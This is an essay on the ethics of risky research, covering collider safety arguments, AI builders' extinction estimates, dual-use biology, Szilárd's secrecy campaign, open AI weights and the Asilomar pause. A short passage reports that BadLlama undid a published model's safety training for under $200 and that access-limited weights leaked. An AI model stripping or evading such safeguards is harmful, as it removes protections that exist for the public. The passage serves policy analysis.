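One in a thousand is a fair, and possibly low, estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. The same article cites an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. We can therefore learn little from a very small risk figure on its own. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider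 would make a black hole that destroyed the Earth, but nobody can be that confident of not having made a mistake.

The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Nobody knows how to estimate it, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, an arithmetical slip in Bethe's notes would not have made the air flammable. The article admits the difficulty but puts the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. It also answers the worry that this would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so dropping it is no more dangerous than holding it.

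Builders can reduce the second term by finding several arguments that don't share the same weaknesses. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, all of which would have to fail before anyone was in danger. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done their damage. The third was that, even if the first two arguments failed, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

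### The collider reviews

Kent's criticism mainly concerned an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

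One group concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and added that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at 2 in 100 million each, the expected number of disasters is one. The other group wrote that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. By then the government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the original paper, and as far as Kent knew, the laboratory never revisited the question.

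Kent stresses that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. The true risk may have been zero, and there were strong theoretical reasons to think strangelets of this kind could not exist. He objected that physicists had presented weak limits as reassuring ones. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified another problem with the argument from survival. If such collisions did destroy planets, anyone left to study the question would live on a planet that had escaped by luck, and would see much the same evidence as we do. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a reassuring limit of less than one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

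### The numbers AI builders give

The builders of frontier AI publicly state much higher risks. Hubinger's figure is above 10 percent within a decade. Nautilus quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who puts the chance of "all dying as a result of superintelligence" at about 50 percent, mostly because of actions in the next few to ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI and said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes both Amodei's and Legg's ranges. It is by If Anyone Builds It, a site that accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence.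 These estimates should not be averaged, because they answer different questions about different periods.

The numbers are personal judgements. None comes from a model whose steps a reader could check, as in the 1946 report. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside a laboratory 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something new. A sceptic could fairly apply Bethe's verdict on Compton's figure here too. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so safety researchers' estimates will tend to skew high. It is also hard to know what a figure of 10 percent means if the person giving it can't say what evidence would lower it to 2.

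*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such numbers with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to rely on rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop any project by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are nowhere near tiny. This reply works only if those claims have some basis, and sceptics doubt that they do.

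The formula for flawed arguments also applies to high estimates of risk. Suppose the reasoning behind a 10 percent estimate has an even chance of being worthless, and that the risk would then be only 1 in 1,000. The combined estimate is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.001 × 0.5), or about 5 percent. Doubt about the reasoning, which multiplied the tiny risk a thousandfold, only halves this one. To reduce the risk to a negligible level, a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that the builders are wrong, and would need an argument to justify that certainty.

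In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence, which he named the Compton constant. But AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one physicists had for how nuclei collide. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer. Mathematical proof comes first, followed by a theory precise enough to estimate the risk, and he thinks AI is unlikely to have either. Next come a safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, then extensive testing alone, and finally "vibes". A company that had to publish a calculated figure might well produce one with false precision, as the collider physicists did. But it would also have to publish its assumptions, and outsiders found the collider physicists' errors by reading theirs.

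### Deaths that nobody agreed to risk

The expected number of deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they will. With 8 billion people alive, Compton's three in a million comes to 24,000 expected deaths, and 10 percent comes to 800 million. These figures put a small chance of a huge loss on the same scale as ordinary losses, but they are not forecasts, since extinction either happens or doesn't.

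Kent applied the method to the Brookhaven collider. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million meant up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He argued that the small chance of losing everyone is at least as bad, because reasonable people are averse to risk and losing a whole population is worse than losing the same number of people separately. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". It can mislead when the probability is only an upper bound, but without it, a one in a million chance of killing ten people looks as serious as a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Counting future generations would make the expected loss far larger, though Kent admits it is unclear whose loss that would be.

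British rules on nuclear waste told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to groups of at most a few hundred people until it was below one in a million per year. Kent calculates that a policy consistent with this would require the risk of killing everyone to be far below one in a million billion per year. Some physicists preferred to compare an experiment's risk with the risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent rejects this because a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. AI would fail even the asteroid test on its builders' own figures, since a 10 percent risk over a decade is about 1 percent a year, or ten million times the asteroid risk. For bridges, whose collapse kills only the people on or under them, engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

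The people who build a dangerous technology have a poor claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. If Buck's story is true, Compton set a limit for all of humanity by himself. Kent wanted limits agreed before any particular experiment was proposed, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the outcome, because scientists who want to run their machine will find most risks acceptable. Saunders asks that the decision be made by the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, or at the very least by people without a conflict of interest. He reports that under OpenAI's risk framework, as it stood when he was there, the chief executive was the main person deciding whether a system was safe enough to deploy, and could overrule an advisory group's objections.

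Pedestrians put up with the risk from motorists partly because they mostly drive too, benefit from the roads, and can vote for lower speed limits. Governments could supply something similar for AI, but no government can do it alone. If an American company were putting the world at risk, a vote in Congress would be much better than a decision by the company's chief executive, but it would still leave out the roughly 96 percent of people who aren't American.

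### Whether stating 10 percent and proceeding is reckless

A builder who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and carries on is reckless only if the risk is unreasonable. The benefits of AI might justify some risk, but they are a much stronger reason to build the technology eventually than to build it at the present speed. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the people now alive. Counting only present lives, the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, and that nobody yet has a plan for the central problem, should expect a year of careful work to have a fair chance of doing that. Saunders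 suggests that benefits should exceed expected harms perhaps tenfold before anyone imposes such a risk, to allow for errors in the calculation. A 10 percent risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be equivalent to saving 8 billion lives.

The charge also depends on whether the person's own work adds to the risk, which varies among people at the same company. The 10 percent figure describes what the whole world might do with AI, not one employee's contribution. A safety researcher whose work lowered the total from 10 percent to 9.999 percent would save 80,000 expected lives, and it would be odd to call that reckless. If an engineer's work raised the total by the same amount, the expected death toll would rise by 80,000, and being a small share of the total would not excuse it. Often neither of them can tell whether their work raises or lowers the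 risk, since work that makes a system safer can also make it easier to sell.

A chief executive has less room for this defence, because he directs the work that makes the systems more powerful. If he believes his own figure, he is knowingly exposing billions of people to a danger they have not accepted. To show that this is not reckless, he would have to show that stopping or slowing down would put them in more danger, usually because others would build the systems anyway. A 75 to 90 percent chance of success is not enough to justify the risk, since a pilot with that chance of landing safely would not be allowed to take off, even if every passenger had chosen to fly.

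## Choosing what to investigate and what to publish

Builders who have estimated a danger still have to decide which experiment to run next and what to do with the result. Biologists call the hard cases dual-use dilemmas. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, say a researcher faces this dilemma when the work could be "used for harm as well as for good". The researcher means well, and the danger comes from other people, such as a terrorist who steals the virus or a government that reads the paper and builds a weapon. Laboratory accidents fall outside this definition because nobody intends the harm.

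*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* distinguishes a researcher's choice to create new knowledge from the choice to spread it. Before doing the research, the researcher can still keep the knowledge from existing but has little idea what it will be. The researcher knows the result by the time of the second choice, but assistants, colleagues and perhaps a conference audience may know it too.

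### Experiments that someone might misuse

Mice periodically overrun parts of Australia, and a group of scientists there tried to control them by altering a mild strain of mousepox to make the mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed all the vaccinated mice, all the mice without immunity and 60 percent of those with genetic resistance, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and vaccination is the main defence against smallpox. When the team published in 2001, readers saw that someone might try to make smallpox resist the vaccine, though nobody knew whether the mousepox result would carry over. An attacker would also first need the smallpox virus, which, as Miller and Selgelid point out, officially exists in only two laboratories.

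The decision to begin seems easy to defend, because the plagues of mice were real, the virus was harmless to people, and nobody was trying to make it deadlier. Miller and Selgelid suggest that nobody could realistically have predicted the danger. But in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001), a letter to the journal that had published the result, the immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that earlier research had pointed to it. If they were right, it is fair to ask whether a reasonable scientist would have noticed, which is the usual test for negligence.

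The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, tried to make such surprises less likely. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern". They would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent or more transmissible, let it infect new species, hide it from diagnosis or detection, or enable its use as a weapon. Earlier policy had focused mostly on controlling dangerous materials and equipment, for instance through export rules. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls the report a departure because it treated research itself as the concern.

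An experiment on the list needed scrutiny but might still be worth doing. For example, a health authority may need to know how a vaccine can fail in order to improve it. The list helps most when researchers already expect one of the seven outcomes. The mousepox team expected infertile mice, so the list would have given them no obvious reason to hesitate.

Defensive research is harder to judge, since scientists may create a dangerous organism to learn how to protect people from it. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued that doing so has no reasonable justification without evidence of a threat. Miller and Selgelid wonder what would count as evidence, and how immediate the threat would have to be. But they agree that when a microbe exists only in a scientist's imagination, making it is unnecessary and too risky. Intelligence that a hostile state already had the organism would weaken this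 objection, but outsiders can rarely check such a claim, and someone might steal the defenders' stock.

### Whether scientists can foresee the uses

Many scientists object that nobody can predict how others will use a discovery. Fermi's neutron experiments of the 1930s support this objection, and Miller and Selgelid warn against confidence in any forecast of misuse, partly because scientists, attackers and security officials all react to one another. *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) describes a more radical version of the objection, from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann regarded science as a system that sorts statements into true and false, not good and bad. He expected science to reach every truth eventually, however unwelcome, because researchers can easily break a ban or avoid it by working in another country.

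The objection is sound for research that is far from any use, but scientists working closer to a use can often foresee more than it allows. *Misuse of Science* (Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues, 2000), a background paper for a Pugwash conference, argues that scientists can foresee the dangerous consequences in many cases and must then try to prevent them. Several physicists thought of a bomb within weeks of hearing about fission. Scientists can also foresee more as their work goes on, so someone who couldn't have predicted a result can still stop when it appears. Benefits are as hard to foresee as harms, so a scientist who ignores unknown dangers because nobody can predict them cannot fairly count unknown cures in favour of the work.

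Delaying the spread of dangerous knowledge can be worthwhile, though Luhmann may be right that bans cannot stop it completely. Miller and Selgelid imagine a researcher who accidentally discovers an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They think the researcher should tell only the scientists needed to develop a vaccine or treatment, and keep the method from the public at least until the remedy is widely available. Even if others were bound to make the same discovery, keeping it secret for a few years could save many lives.

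Ehni proposes four duties for scientists: to leave some research undone, to look systematically for possible misuse, to inform the authorities about it, and to keep dangerous results secret. He regards these as imperfect duties in Kant's sense, which bind a person but leave room for judgment about when and how to act on them. He also wants scientific institutions to take on as much of the burden as possible. That seems right, because the duties can conflict, as when a thorough search for possible misuse may produce the knowledge that an attacker lacks.

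### The call not to create mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists called on their colleagues not to create mirror life, which did not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use only one of them. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, most plausibly a bacterium at first, would be built from molecules of the opposite form.

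*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by hosts of a conference on the subject, explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not respond to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect. It could use fewer nutrients, but a sturdy mirror bacterium might survive outside the laboratory and cause lethal infections in many species.

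Much of this is extrapolation. According to the Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Nobody can fully settle the matter without making the organism. The case against making it is still strong, because the organism itself offers hardly any benefit. The hoped-for medicines would come from mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and can't reproduce.

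Several of the 38 researchers who warned about mirror life had regarded creating it as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. Researchers who abandon such a goal are more credible than critics with nothing to lose, although these researchers gave up less than someone close to success would have, since they estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. The group published a 299-page technical report with its warning, so it also had to judge that alerting other scientists was worth the risk of giving somebody the idea.

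By October 2026 the call had produced wide agreement but few binding rules. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out how to govern them. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee joined the calls for a worldwide moratorium. In July a footnote to the United States Government's (2026) *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists and policy experts met in Singapore at the end of September. But no global rule forbids making mirror organisms, and the American ban doesn't cover private funding.

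*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed on that point. People disagree about how early research should stop, since the techniques that might lead to a mirror bacterium also yield useful drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Although the cell is not mirror life, it suggests that the decade thought to remain before mirror life is possible could shrink, and Dario Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten it considerably. The commentary in The Straits Times proposes closer scrutiny as researchers combine more of the necessary capabilities,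 instead of a single red line. This would require someone to monitor laboratories that take no public money.

### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

A scientist can decide alone not to run an experiment, but keeping a result secret requires everyone who knows it to cooperate. Szilárd faced this problem in 1939. If uranium nuclei released neutrons when they split, those neutrons could split other nuclei, making a chain reaction possible. On 2 February he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to look for such neutrons, and raised the possibility of not publishing the results.

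Fermi, by then in New York, was reluctant too. By Szilárd's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

In March, experimenters in New York and Paris found the neutrons. The New York physicists asked their journal to hold back their papers, but Joliot-Curie's group had already sent its own to *Nature*, which printed it. Szilárd's allies then cabled the Paris group to ask it to withhold further results. Joliot-Curie refused, saying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because the American press had already heard about related work. The New York papers and a French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission came out in April. Two days after the estimate appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm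 Groth, in Hamburg, wrote to the German army about the prospect of nuclear explosives, though they may have reached the idea without it.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. He and Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. They did not publish the measurement, at Szilárd's urging and to Fermi's annoyance. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce, and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Publishing the American measurement might have exposed Bothe's mistake. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because German officials may have known that purer graphite would work and thought it too expensive.

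American journals later withheld fission papers in general. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission, and this prompted him to write to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Hatz summarises Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilárd, in which she credits him with limited or ambiguous success. She thinks his campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could do. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's point that Soviet spies defeated even the Manhattan Project's security, and other researchers' warning that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberation. Secrecy damaged the review of atmospheric ignition in this way.

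The physicists were unlikely to go further and keep their governments out of it altogether by agreeing not to press for a bomb. Atiyah and colleagues mention the view that they could have done so, since governments lacked the knowledge to start on their own. But even Szilárd wanted secrecy mainly to keep the bomb from Germany, and four months after Joliot-Curie's refusal he drafted the letter that warned Roosevelt about it.

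### The bird flu papers and the rules that followed

Governments classify much weapons-related nuclear research from the start, while biology has a tradition of almost complete openness. Miller and Selgelid find this ironic, because biological weapons take less money, equipment and expertise than nuclear ones. They suggest that a discovery in biology is more often useful for both medicine and weapons, so more is lost by keeping it secret. They also reject the claim that any restriction would stop science from progressing. Openness is a matter of degree, since industry keeps trade secrets and nuclear physicists have worked under censorship for decades, although they drew on earlier work that anyone could read. In 2003 a group of journal editors accepted that a paper's potential harm might occasionally outweigh its benefits, and that they should then change the paper or not publish it.

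The hardest test of that principle came in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of the known patients had died. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of influenza specialists, favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

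The board no longer thought that the papers would directly enable an attack, and it had heard that the details might help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome it did. In 2012 there was also no workable system for giving the full details only to people with security clearance, one example of the third option that Miller and Selgelid had recommended looking for in such cases. Fouchier had also described his findings at a conference in Malta before the board gave its advice.

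Because review at publication comes so late, American officials turned to funding. In October 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, they paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, those likely to make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. They lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review proposals one by one. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 an executive order suspended the funding again. A July 2026 policy replaces the 2024 rules, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the government's health preparedness agency.

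The new policy prohibits federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a group that campaigns against such work, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) points out that most of the seven were on the 2004 list and that they would cover the ferret experiments. The Research Council wrote the 2004 list to prompt review, but it has largely become a list of prohibitions.

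Less clear cases can still receive funding if an independent federal body finds that they don't meet the definition. The scientist in charge must assess each proposal and sign the assessment. If prohibited results look possible during the work, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report them may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Douglas said in 2003 that scientists must watch for consequences throughout a project, and these rules now require American biologists with federal grants to do so.

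Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a shift from lists of particular pathogens to rules for any organism that might produce such an outcome. A list is clearer, but mousepox would probably not have been on it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the broader wording is too vague. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts worry the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

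Large gaps remain in US oversight. The government concedes that it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work, and it generally allows researchers to design organisms on a computer as long as nobody makes them. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review of what they publish. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies finish writing their detailed guidance and the new review system is in place.

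### Releasing the weights of an AI model

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. If a company keeps them on its own computers, it can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can run a copy, and the company can't delete those copies if it later discovers a danger. A journal can't recall a paper from its readers either, but someone who reads about a virus still needs skill, materials and a laboratory, while someone who downloads weights already has a working system and needs only computers to run it.

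Users can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a model that Meta had published. Limiting release to approved researchers can fail too. Meta tried this with an earlier model in February 2023, and someone posted a copy online within about a week.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can examine the model, universities and small firms can build on it without asking permission, and a few companies have less power over everyone else. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning what an attacker could do with the weights beyond what existing tools allow. They also argued that research had not yet measured it well. Marginal risk is the right comparison, but a company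 that uses it has to consider how people will improve the model after its release. If every company compares its model only with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

A third option may exist here as well. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from the training text of small models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and lost little of their other ability. They could still use such information when a user supplied it, so the method offers only partial protection. Because published weights can't be recalled, a company can also first run a model on its own servers for some months, while it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

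### When any one group can go ahead

Szilárd needed every laboratory to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie could publish without anyone's agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). (Thomas Douglas is not the Douglas who replied to Bridgman.) They suppose that several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and that each group's estimate of the consequences is slightly wrong. If each group acts on its own estimate, the step is taken even if only the most optimistic group favours it, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

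Suppose ten groups could each publish a result that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes. With fifty groups, that chance rises to about 92 percent. Ten groups would each have to cut their own chance of error to about half a percent to bring the overall chance down to 5 percent.

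The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and talk to each other tend to be right or wrong together, so the true chance that at least one goes ahead would usually be lower than calculated. But when one group is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They can pool their evidence, treat the restraint of others as a sign that they themselves have missed something, or defer to the group, such as by accepting a majority vote or an institution's decision. Under majority vote, six of the ten groups would have to err at once, which has a probability of about three in a million if their errors are independent. The same reasoning applies when any one group could block something useful to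 everybody. But a researcher who decides not to do an experiment doesn't stop others from doing it, so that decision doesn't need a vote.

Deferring to the group works badly when its members share a bias. AI companies all gain from releasing products, so a vote among them might correct one firm's misjudgment but wouldn't remove the bias they share. Deference also fails when one member has evidence it can't share, when secrecy keeps groups from knowing about each other, or when only the careful groups defer, which leaves the decision to the careless ones. Some groups also have no right to settle the question. Influenza researchers know the most about influenza, but that doesn't entitle them to accept a risk on behalf of everyone who might catch it. Someone with one of these reasons for ignoring the group should still ask whether the reason is a convenient one, and should be especially wary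 if it favours an irreversible step.

### Six questions for a researcher

A researcher can ask the following questions before starting a piece of work and again before releasing it:

1. What good would it do, and could a safer approach do nearly as much? *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* makes the search for alternatives part of the dilemma itself.
2. How bad could the consequences of misuse or an accident be?
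3. How much skill, money and material would someone need to misuse it?
4. What defence exists, and would the people at risk have it in time?
5. Could anyone undo the step afterwards?
6. Who else could take the step or prevent it, and what do they think?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. Mirror life does badly on the first question, so a researcher hardly needs to ask the others. The answer to the second determines how reassuring the later answers must be.

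Suppose the mousepox team had asked these questions about publication in 2001, after getting its result. The finding might have helped with pest control, and it would have warned health officials that a vaccine could fail. If it carried over to smallpox, which had killed about three in ten of the people it infected, the consequences could have been catastrophic. Misuse would have required only ordinary laboratory skills, but it would also have required the smallpox virus, which was very hard to obtain. The vaccine might not have worked, and no approved drug existed. Nobody could withdraw the result once it was in print, and Koepsell notes that the team also presented it on a conference poster. Other laboratories could probably have repeated the work, and if Müllbacher and Lobigs were right that existing research had pointed to the result, secrecy would not have delayed its discovery elsewhere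 for long.

These answers support publishing the finding, after a private warning to health authorities. They give much less support to printing the full details, which the warning didn't need. Other scientists would have needed the details to check the result, but the editors could have shared them with a few scientists in confidence. If the team had asked the same questions before the experiment, it would probably have decided to go ahead, since the virus was harmless to people, unless it had shown its plan to someone who knew the earlier research as well as Müllbacher and Lobigs did.

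## Pausing research by agreement

A researcher who holds back alone leaves every other laboratory free to go ahead, as Szilárd found in 1939. But in 1974 a group of molecular biologists persuaded laboratories in many countries to put off the same experiments for about seven months. People who want to slow AI have since looked to their example.

### From one deferred experiment to a general halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He then planned to insert the hybrid into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain that escaped might carry tumour genes from person to person. Berg thought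 the fear was exaggerated, but the colleagues he consulted could not rule it out. He made the hybrid molecule in a test tube, published the result in 1972, and put off inserting it into bacteria.

Soon many more people could do such work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found an easy way to insert foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. Boyer described the method that June in New Hampshire at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small research meetings. Most of those who voted there supported sending a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A much narrower majority supported publishing the letter, which *Science* printed in September.

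The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a second letter. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They advised caution about inserting other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone has established, researchers deferred both kinds of experiment as asked.

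### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Nobody could measure the risk, and the participants argued about it for three days. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for what became known as biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory so that an escape would matter much less. On the third evening, lawyers explained that an injured technician could sue, and that outsiders would impose rules if the scientists produced none. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it in the morning.

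The statement matched precautions to estimated risk. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. DNA from warm-blooded animals required stricter containment than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks and showers. Participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

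In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, the guidelines allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, at the University of Alabama, had by then bred a strain that needed chemicals missing from the gut and died in bile, though it took him far longer than people at Asilomar had expected.

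Researchers then tested whether the experiments were as dangerous as feared. In 1979 a team at the NIH reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of that year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Cohen supplied the plasmid many of them wanted and asked recipients to promise not to use it for hazardous experiments. Public bodies paid for most of the research, so scientists who ignored the letter risked losing grants as well as their reputation. There was little money to be made yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the halt. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first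 big company in the field, in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists of 1975 mostly worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about commercial interests, but that this was no longer true.

Stopping was also a small sacrifice, because a biologist who gave up cloning tumour viruses for seven months had plenty of other experiments to do. People who thought the danger serious and people who thought it imaginary could both accept the use of Brenner's weakened bacteria.

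### What the critics said

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers had reduced a large political question to a technical one about containment. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later said they had done so deliberately, because time was short and safety was the urgent matter. That is a fair reason for a four-day meeting to ignore gene therapy, which was then far off, but a poor reason to ignore weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to germ warfare. The moratorium did not affect that programme and succeeded only among laboratories that worked openly.

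Critics also say that self-regulation prevented legislation. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. Companies that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow the guidelines. Defenders reply that the NIH could loosen its guidelines within a few years as evidence came in, whereas Congress might have left a strict statute in force for decades. That advantage depended on the danger turning out to be small. If the evidence had shown a greater danger, the NIH could not have required private firms to follow stricter rules.

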